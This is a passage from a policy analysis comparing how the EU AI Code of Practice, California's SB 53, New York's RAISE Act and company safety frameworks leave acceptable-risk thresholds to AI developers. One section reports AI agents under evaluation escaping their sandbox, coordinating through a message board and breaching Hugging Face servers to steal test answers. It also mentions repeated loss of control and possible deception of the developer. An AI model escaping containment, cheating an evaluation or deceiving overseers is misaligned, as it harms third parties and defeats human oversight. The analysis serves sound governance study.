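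A company that considers loss of control far-fetched must still define tiers for it and test for it. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, expressed concern that the Code defined risks outside an established scientific consensus.

The bigger dispute was about large-scale discrimination, which the drafters took off the list of risks that every company had to assess. The first two drafts had included it, and the second gave the example of a biased model that passes illegal discrimination on to many products built with it. The third draft classed discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights and democracy as risks "for potential consideration". Companies still had to assess such a risk if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, but they would decide for themselves whether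 it met those conditions.

### Who objected, and who defended the change

On 25 March 2025, politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission against narrowing the agreed law through a code of practice. Their letter, which Meyer (2025) published in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, called this "dangerous, undemocratic" and said it "was never the intention" of the agreement. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, suspected that American pressure had played a part. The signatories also included a minister who had negotiated the Act, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise 'great concern'*.

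Civil society groups also had practical objections. The second draft had required every company to assess discrimination. According to the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), developers could now argue that they need not tell European companies building on their models about optional risks they had not selected.

Part of the drafters' defence was that other laws, including data protection law and the AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems, dealt with these risks better. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes this claim one law at a time. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights. Much of the AI Act's protection applies to finished systems rather than to the models inside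 them.

Suppose the hiring company builds its software on another developer's general-purpose model, which has learned to associate a certain dialect with low ability. CDT argues that Article 9 would not catch the problem, because the hiring company cannot redesign the model. This seems too strong, since the company could test its software on that dialect and switch to a different model. But every company that builds on the model would have to find the fault separately, perhaps knowing little about the training data, while the model's developer could look for it once.

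The drafters also argued from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which is risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs call this the core of the definition. Older and simpler models also discriminate, so on this reading ordinary bias is not a systemic risk.

The wording supports the chairs but isn't conclusive. The same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, and a recital of the Act gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. CDT also cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If bias can grow with capability, some discrimination might meet even the narrow test.

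The final text is a partial retreat from earlier drafts. When signatories list possible risks, they must now draw on examples that include discrimination and threats to privacy and democratic processes. But they must fully assess such a risk only if they conclude that it is systemic, which requires, among other things, that it be specific to the most advanced capabilities. They must also describe how they reached their conclusions, so the AI Office can ask why a signatory left out discrimination.

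This episode complicates the critics' case against process rules. Elected legislators did name fundamental rights in the Act, but unelected experts then decided that companies need not always assess them in full, and left each company to judge when a full assessment was needed.

### Two developers with the same estimate

Suppose two developers each estimate that their new model has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people. The lenient developer accepts any risk below 1 in 1,000. The strict one accepts only risks below 1 in 100,000. The lenient developer releases its model and the strict one doesn't, although the two models are equally dangerous. (Under the Code, both would have to define their tiers by capability and could add probabilities like these. Their policies would then be harder to compare than they are here.)

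At the lenient limit, the expected toll is

100,000 × 1/1,000 = 100 deaths a year

and at the strict limit it is one.

The AI Office would have an easy case against the lenient developer if it had skipped a step, for example by failing to set criteria before release or to look for outside evaluators. It could also dispute the safety margin. If the estimate might be too low by a factor of 20, the true risk could be

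20 × 1/10,000 = 1/500

which is above even the lenient limit. If the estimate might be too low only by a factor of five, the risk could be 1 in 2,000 and the model would pass. The Office's experts can argue about which factor the evidence supports, although how much doubt to allow for is partly a value choice.

If the margin is sound, the Office has to argue that 1 in 1,000 is too high. It can reject a poor justification for that limit, but to reject a careful one it needs its own view of how much risk is acceptable, which neither Article 55 nor the Code provides.

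The Office might argue that frameworks must be state of the art and that the strict developer's framework is better. But the Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which fits a testing method better than a willingness to take risks. The second and third drafts stated that a state-of-the-art framework need not be the "most conservative". The final text omits that sentence, which may help the Office a little.

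It could hardly object to the strict developer, because neither the Act nor the Code requires a company to release a model, however useful that model might be to medical researchers. But under its own criteria, the strict developer must also stop using the model internally until it has reduced the risk.

The strict developer could also change its criteria. Signatories may update their frameworks if they record how and why, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The chapter does not expressly forbid a looser limit, so the developer could watch its rival's sales for a few months, adopt the limit of 1 in 1,000 and release its model. The AI Office would see the change and could challenge the reasons, but it would face the same difficulty as before.

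The total risk is another problem. The Code's test applies to each company separately, and the chairs assumed that between five and 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. If each released one model just under the lenient limit, and the risks were independent, the yearly chance of at least one disaster would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)^5 ≈ 0.005 with five companies

1 − (1 − 0.001)^15 ≈ 0.015 with 15

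or about 1 in 200 and 1 in 67. Someone living in the EU would be exposed to all of these models at once, but each company has to justify only its own share. Even if every company chose its limit conscientiously, a public body would still have reason to set one for the total.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model through the AI Office. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August.

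The Office can request information and check a company's justification against its evidence without taking a position on how much risk is acceptable. But if it ordered a company that had followed its own criteria to withdraw a model, it would have to explain why those criteria were wrong, and the company could challenge that explanation in court. The first such case would probably do more to define acceptable risk than the Code does.

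To win a dispute with a developer, the AI Office would need staff who can argue with the company's engineers. When the Code came out, its chairs called for 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit and 200 to implement the whole Act. If the unit supervised five to 15 companies, it would have about seven to 20 people for each. The chairs praised the existing staff but said there were too few of them, and that constant deadlines left nobody to follow developments at the frontier. They recommended paying technical experts much more than usual, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. A small staff can check that a report is complete much more easily than it can show that an estimate is wrong.

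### Responsibility inside the company

On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, guidance on another part of the Code, Commitment 8. This commitment requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The report compares these rules with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a detailed checklist.

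The division of labour matters because of the conflict of interest that Bamberger described. A company can satisfy the Code by assigning risk monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or products. That executive has less to gain from a release and may be readier to object to it. But the assurance goes to the company's own board or a similar body, so the arrangement makes the company's judgment more careful without giving outsiders a part in it.

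### Discretion over biological risk

Providers also have a lot of freedom in how they measure risk. In October 2026 GovAI, a research organisation, found that the existing requirements give providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and document biological risks and report them to the AI Office. Providers use different methods and baselines, which makes their results hard to compare.

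Researchers often measure biological risk as uplift, the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a dangerous task. In an imaginary trial, 10% of novices complete a laboratory task unaided, 12% do so with an internet search, and 18% with the model. The uplift is eight percentage points compared with unaided novices and six compared with those who searched the internet. If two companies both set their tier at seven points but use different baselines, the model reaches the tier only at the company that compares it with unaided novices. A common limit on acceptable risk would therefore achieve little unless companies also measured risk in the same way.

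GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold. It also found that evaluations less consistently cover "trusted access" programmes, in which selected users get access on special terms, although these programmes may change a model's biological risk considerably. Companies could adopt some of its recommendations under the present Code, but others need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. The chairs had suggested reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027.

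## What California's SB 53 decides and leaves open

California's SB 53 leaves even more to developers than the Code does. A company that signs the Code must at least write a test for acceptable risk and hold back a model that fails it. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and follow them, but it sets no minimum standard for the plans. A September 2025 analysis by a California Assembly committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

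### The companies and harms the law covers

The law applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later training. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to build and another 3 × 10^25 to refine qualifies, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The imaginary hiring company doesn't train models on this scale, so SB 53 does not apply to it.

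The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
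- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Elected legislators made these value choices. They left out discrimination and large-scale manipulation, the second of which every signatory of the Code must assess. They decided that a fall in a company's share price is not property damage and that harm is counted one incident at a time. If a model helped 100 separate attackers kill 20 people each, none of the attacks would reach the threshold despite 2,000 deaths in total, while a single attack that killed 51 people would.

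The legislature specified how severe a catastrophe must be, but not how likely it must be for the risk to count as "material." The two developers in the earlier example each estimated a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills 100,000 people. Both would have to agree that such a disaster is large enough to count, but one might treat the chance as material and the other might not.

### What the developer decides

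A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including outside testing, security, incident response and the risks of using its models internally. One of the ten is how it defines the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer sets these thresholds without state approval, and it also chooses its safeguards. It must explain how it uses outside evaluators, but the law doesn't specify how many it needs or what they must be allowed to see.

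The developer also decides whether to release a model. Its framework must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when making that decision. By the time of release, it must publish summaries of those assessments and their results, and disclose how far outsiders took part. But SB 53 doesn't forbid a company to release a model after finding the risk high. As Moses (2026) writes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, "Nothing sets a substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release."

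Developers must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

### Promises a company can rewrite

SB 53 legally requires a large developer to comply with whatever safety framework it has published. Companies had published these frameworks voluntarily for years, and one that ignored its own risked mainly embarrassment. Now a violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. Only the state attorney general can sue for that penalty. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

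Suppose those two developers write their limits into their frameworks, 1 in 1,000 for the lenient one and 1 in 100,000 for the strict one, and then release their models. Only the strict developer has broken the law, although the models are equally dangerous. A company's lawyers will see that a modest or vague promise is safer to publish than a demanding one.

As under the Code, the strict developer could instead loosen its limit before the release. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need permission, and the law does not require the justification to be convincing. Press criticism might still hurt the developer, particularly if the change came just before a profitable launch.

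The penalty is small for companies of this size. For one that barely qualifies as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine is many times larger. But California's fines could add up over repeated violations, and a finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

### The standard of care that California and New York dropped

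SB 53 replaced a more demanding bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. His SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have barred them from releasing a model if that risk remained. It would also have required developers to undergo annual outside audits and keep the ability to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that eight of California's representatives in Congress had written to him calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical". In his veto message, Newsom objected to regulating models by their size and cost whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. SB 53 nevertheless kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

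New York weakened its rules in the same way within a single bill. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that modeled it on California's law and removed the ban.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
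|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 50 people or $1 billion | 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

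A "reasonable care" standard would not have set a numerical limit on acceptable risk either, and the developer would still have judged first. But a court could then have found that judgment unreasonable, as in a negligence case. Under SB 53, when the attorney general accuses a company of breaking its framework, the court compares the company's conduct with the framework the company itself wrote. The move to disclosure therefore removed a public body's chance to decide, case by case, whether a developer had accepted too much risk.

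In exchange, a developer can check whether it has followed its own plan far more easily than it can predict what a judge will find reasonable, and the state needs less expertise to bring a case. Anyone can read and compare the plans. SB 53 also became law, unlike SB 1047.

Lawmakers weakened SB 53 before passing it. A California Assembly analysis from July 2025 describes a version that required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The final law omits these audits, even though they would have left every value choice with the company. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

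Without audits, the state depends heavily on employees to report broken promises. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report to the attorney general or federal authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But late amendments narrowed the group it protects, as Winshell reported that December. The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across a concealed test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

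### The first alleged breaches

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". The watchdog interpreted OpenAI's framework as requiring special safeguards at that level against models that deceive people or sabotage safety research. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this model could not.

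*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range independence and relied on substitute tests. The company had written the rule, interpreted it, and chosen the test that showed it had complied. A court could disagree with OpenAI's reading only if the attorney general sued, and his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

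The Midas Project made a simpler accusation in September. In a new framework published in May, OpenAI had promised to assign each new model a numbered risk tier for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the documents for OpenAI's next three major releases. OpenAI had assessed those models under an older framework, which the watchdog says does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

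This allegation is much easier to check than the one in February, because anyone can look for the missing tiers. SB 53 seems to work best when a developer's promises are this specific, but it has less influence over which rules the developer sets. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project. OpenAI disputes both accusations, and no court has ruled on either.

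### The attack California did not need to hear about

A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities. Some of the AI agents escaped their closed environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to the evaluation. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents communicated through a message board they had found, and 700 joined the attack.

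SB 53's list of dangerous conduct includes a cyberattack without human oversight and an escape from the developer's control. But an Office of Emergency Services official told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why SB 53 arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident involving its agents. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents may well have deceived the company in this way outside such a test, but the greater risk is harder to establish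 because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because a developer must report an incident only if it involved deception or greater danger, and officials often need the information in a report to tell whether it did. Even a mandatory report need only give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. New York and Illinois define these incidents the same way, so their laws probably would not have covered the attack either.

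The public learned about the failure because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI then let in investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research but restricted them to an 18-day period. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had responded properly to what it knew. OpenAI therefore decided how much outsiders could find out about its own failure.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is defending his own bill, and annual audits might not have found the flaw in the test environment. But they would have given an outsider a regular chance to look for it without an invitation from OpenAI.

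### A lawsuit under older laws

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His office had subpoenaed the company in September. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance on its first page. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed warning signs and failed to follow its own policies. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

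Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and pointed to reports it had published and safeguards it had strengthened.

The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised. A judge can consider whether the company's conduct endangered the public, and could find its safeguards inadequate even if they matched its framework exactly. SB 53 allows this because it expressly preserves developers' other legal duties. It overrides local rules on catastrophic AI risk, but the state's courts and legislature can still demand more of developers. On this point, the critics' charge of delegation is weaker against California than against the EU, whose AI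 Act may prevent national parliaments from adding to providers' duties.

### Whether disclosure leads to better rules

SB 53's defenders see it as a first step. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act too soon and may let people come to harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, makes them disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies some power to check their claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules, as defenders of process rules generally hope they will.

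California has continued to legislate. In September 2026 Newsom signed bills on independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). According to Moses, one creates a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors and another requires AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither obliges a developer to hire an auditor. Newsom also ordered state agencies to make recommendations by 16 November on mandatory outside checks, shutdown powers and wider incident reporting. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed.

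So new evidence did change the politics within a year. But this only partly supports the defenders' theory, because the most important evidence came from a disclosure by OpenAI and Hugging Face that SB 53 did not require. Without it, the state might have learned nothing. The law's built-in review is also narrow. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, but not to the rules on which incidents they must report or how much risk they may accept. Ziosi accepts that California needs fuller information on serious incidents and stronger outside evaluation.

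### The federal dispute over who decides

Congress could pass a law that overrides some or all of SB 53. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and Moses lists California's among the task force's targets. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would set federal disclosure requirements for leading models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*.

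Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants Congress to go well beyond disclosure. His plan, published in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block training runs it considered too risky. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the essay also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic. Anthropic chose that delay itself, but under the plan the government could impose one on any developer.

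David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He means that a leading company is shaping the rules to suit itself. In October he had attacked a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for covering models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he warned that the lower threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, but said some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies".

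Congress could meet that objection by raising the threshold, but the deeper disagreement would be harder to settle. Sacks holds that ensuring safety is up to the developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, while Amodei would give the government a veto. The charge of capture doesn't show which of them is right. Anthropic might well benefit from rules that burden smaller rivals, but the government could also use that veto against Anthropic.

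A veto would also need a standard. If Congress did not define "too risky", officials would make that value choice instead of companies. Unlike developers under SB 53, they would normally have to give reasons that a court could review. But they could also use the threat of a veto to influence a model's political answers. Congress could reduce this danger by listing the harms that justify a veto, as California did in defining catastrophic risk, and by setting the level of risk that triggers one, which California did not do.

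Neither side can count on winning soon. Members of the Congress that takes office in January 2027 want stricter AI rules, but the president favours light regulation and could veto any bill, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. The compromise most likely to pass may be a federal disclosure law that also stops states from going further. Developers would then still set their own thresholds, as they do under SB 53, and California would lose the power to replace them.

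## What developers chose in their published safety and values documents

AI companies were setting their own thresholds before any of these laws required them to. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and other companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish their own. These documents show how developers use the freedom the law leaves them. Most describe disasters to prevent and tests to run, but don't specify how much risk of those disasters the company will accept.

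### Grades for twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They weighted each criterion by importance and scored each framework on it from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

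Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%. A typical framework therefore lacks much that at least one competitor already has, so the low scores are only partly due to immature science.

The companies did especially badly at defining a risk tolerance, the most risk they are willing to accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. The better frameworks at least describe the outcomes they are meant to prevent. xAI names attacks that cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would be above xAI's line and below OpenAI's. (It would also be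 well above the line in SB 53.)

None of the twelve combined severity with probability. A company that names only the outcome has not decided how likely that outcome can be before it holds back a model, whether one in a billion or one in ten. It still has to decide which models to release, and Stelling and colleagues point out that its choice of safeguards then implies a risk tolerance that outsiders can't easily examine.

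Almost every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance on its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning research and information from industry forums. Some developers have consulted the public about how their models should behave, but the frameworks don't describe consulting the public about how much catastrophic risk to accept.

### What the grades can and cannot show

Outsiders can hold a company only to what it has published, so Stelling and colleagues gave lower marks for phrases such as "may consider" than for firm commitments. But they graded only the documents, so a careful company with a terse framework could score worse than a careless company with a detailed one.

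Companies may also break their promises. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a report on the model's test results, although xAI's framework committed it to sharing them. An earlier draft of that framework had set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity tests. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version of August 2025.

A company can get a high mark without being strict, because a clearly defined threshold earns credit even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model.

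The ranking also depends on the graders' own value judgments. Anthropic leads only because of its governance score, 49% against OpenAI's 35%. Without that area, the averages would be

Anthropic: (26 + 21 + 41) ÷ 3 ≈ 29%

OpenAI: (32 + 28 + 38) ÷ 3 ≈ 33%

and OpenAI would come first. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42, as it disclosed. These problems hardly affect the findings on risk tolerance. When nearly every company scores close to zero on a criterion, no choice of weights would change the picture.

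### Capabilities in place of risks

Safety-critical industries often set numerical limits on acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. The company adds safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon.

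Capability thresholds have a practical advantage. A company can test what a model can do before releasing it, whereas nobody has a long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate their frequency. But capability is only one part of risk. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One gives access to 500 vetted laboratories and the other to 100 million anonymous users. If one user in a million in each group would attempt an attack, the expected numbers of attempts are

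500 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.0005

100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100

The models would reach the same threshold despite this difference. Ziosi and colleagues criticize capability thresholds more generally for often neglecting outside conditions, including who might attack and how. They also find these thresholds poorly suited to harms that performance tests don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

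Even a precise threshold may not express a level of risk. One of OpenAI's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up its own development. A model reaches it if OpenAI can achieve a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. An auditor could check whether a model had reached this threshold, but would not learn from it how likely a disaster had become or what likelihood OpenAI considered acceptable.

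### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the difference it makes compared with some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models.

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack was 1% before advanced AI existed and 1.4% a year ago. It is 1.8% now that rival models are on sale, and one more release would raise it to 2%. The company behind that release will accept an increase of up to half a percentage point.

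| Baseline | Chance before | Chance after | Increase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 point | Hold back |
| A year ago | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.6 points | Hold back |
| Rivals' models on sale | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.2 points | Release |

The company and its critics can agree on every probability in the table and on the half-point limit, and still disagree about whether to release the model, because they disagree about what the company is responsible for. If risk is measured against today's market, the company is responsible only for the difference its own decision makes. This is reasonable if holding back would achieve little because attackers would use another model. Measuring against a world before AI makes the company responsible for its part in a danger the whole industry has created, which is also reasonable, since the public never accepted the earlier increases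 in risk.

The market baseline also lets small increases in risk add up. If five companies release models in turn, and each adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk, all five pass the half-point test, but together they raise the risk from 1% to 3%. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to the frog that fails to notice the water getting hotter.

European transport regulators use a similar-sounding principle, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art. But a new train usually replaces an old one, so the old one's risk disappears, whereas a new AI model normally joins the models already on sale.

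### Four frameworks compared

The table compares Anthropic's current policy with the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Meta, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main harms covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, AI evading control | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks |
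| What stops work | No fixed level of risk; delay is compulsory in two competitive situations | A "Critical" capability without adequate safeguards | No clear, binding commitment to stop | A catastrophic threat that the model would "uniquely enable", if safeguards fail |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | Decides whether delay is compulsory | Can affect which safeguards are adequate | Can affect whether it adopts its recommended safeguards | A rival with the same capability may mean the model is no longer unique |

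All four developers' policies cover chemical and biological weapons, but they differ on other harms. Only Google DeepMind has thresholds for manipulation. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, the danger OpenAI focused on most in 2026. None of the policies treats discrimination as a main risk.

OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for deciding which risks to include. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. These criteria are value choices too. A harm that builds up slowly, such as many small acts of discrimination, could fail the last criterion however large it became. Cohere, which has one of the shorter lists, leaves out self-replicating AI because research on the danger is immature. Another company could treat the same lack of evidence as a reason for caution.

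The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies. Anthropic's best-known safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), uses it for dangers such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. An attack that killed 60 people could be catastrophic under California's SB 53 but fall far short of the policy's meaning. Anthropic deals with the legal definition in separate compliance documents, so breaching the policy does not necessarily break California law.

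Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk "below acceptable levels". The policy did not give a number for "acceptable", but the commitment applied whatever Anthropic's competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

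The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. It publishes reports on its models' risks and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify those risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the board.

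Anthropic's reason for the change is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, they let the careless ones set the pace and lose influence and the chance to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* defends the change with qualifications, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

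If Anthropic had left in place a promise it expected to break, it would have misled the public. But some people had joined or supported the company because of that promise, and they could not take those decisions back.

Anthropic's policy now requires it to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level of capability can make such an argument, and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither situation applies if a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but its policy doesn't require it to.

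The policy is therefore least demanding when the industry may be most dangerous. Two developers with identical policies could both go ahead without breaking a rule if each was convinced that the other was careless. Anthropic, whose framework scored highest, recognises the problem and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate, instead of leaving each company to judge its own.

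The older policy also made safeguards depend partly on competitors. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same capability without equivalent ones. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Meta's condition for stopping includes the word "uniquely", which has a similar effect. If a rival releases a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model may no longer meet the condition, although the attack is just as deadly.

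Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This pressure gives developers more reason to adopt safeguards that recruits can see and admire than to accept a long delay that would lose them their market position.

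### Thresholds that companies reached in 2026

Developers can easily promise to stop at a level that no model has reached. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had to apply thresholds that had once seemed distant.

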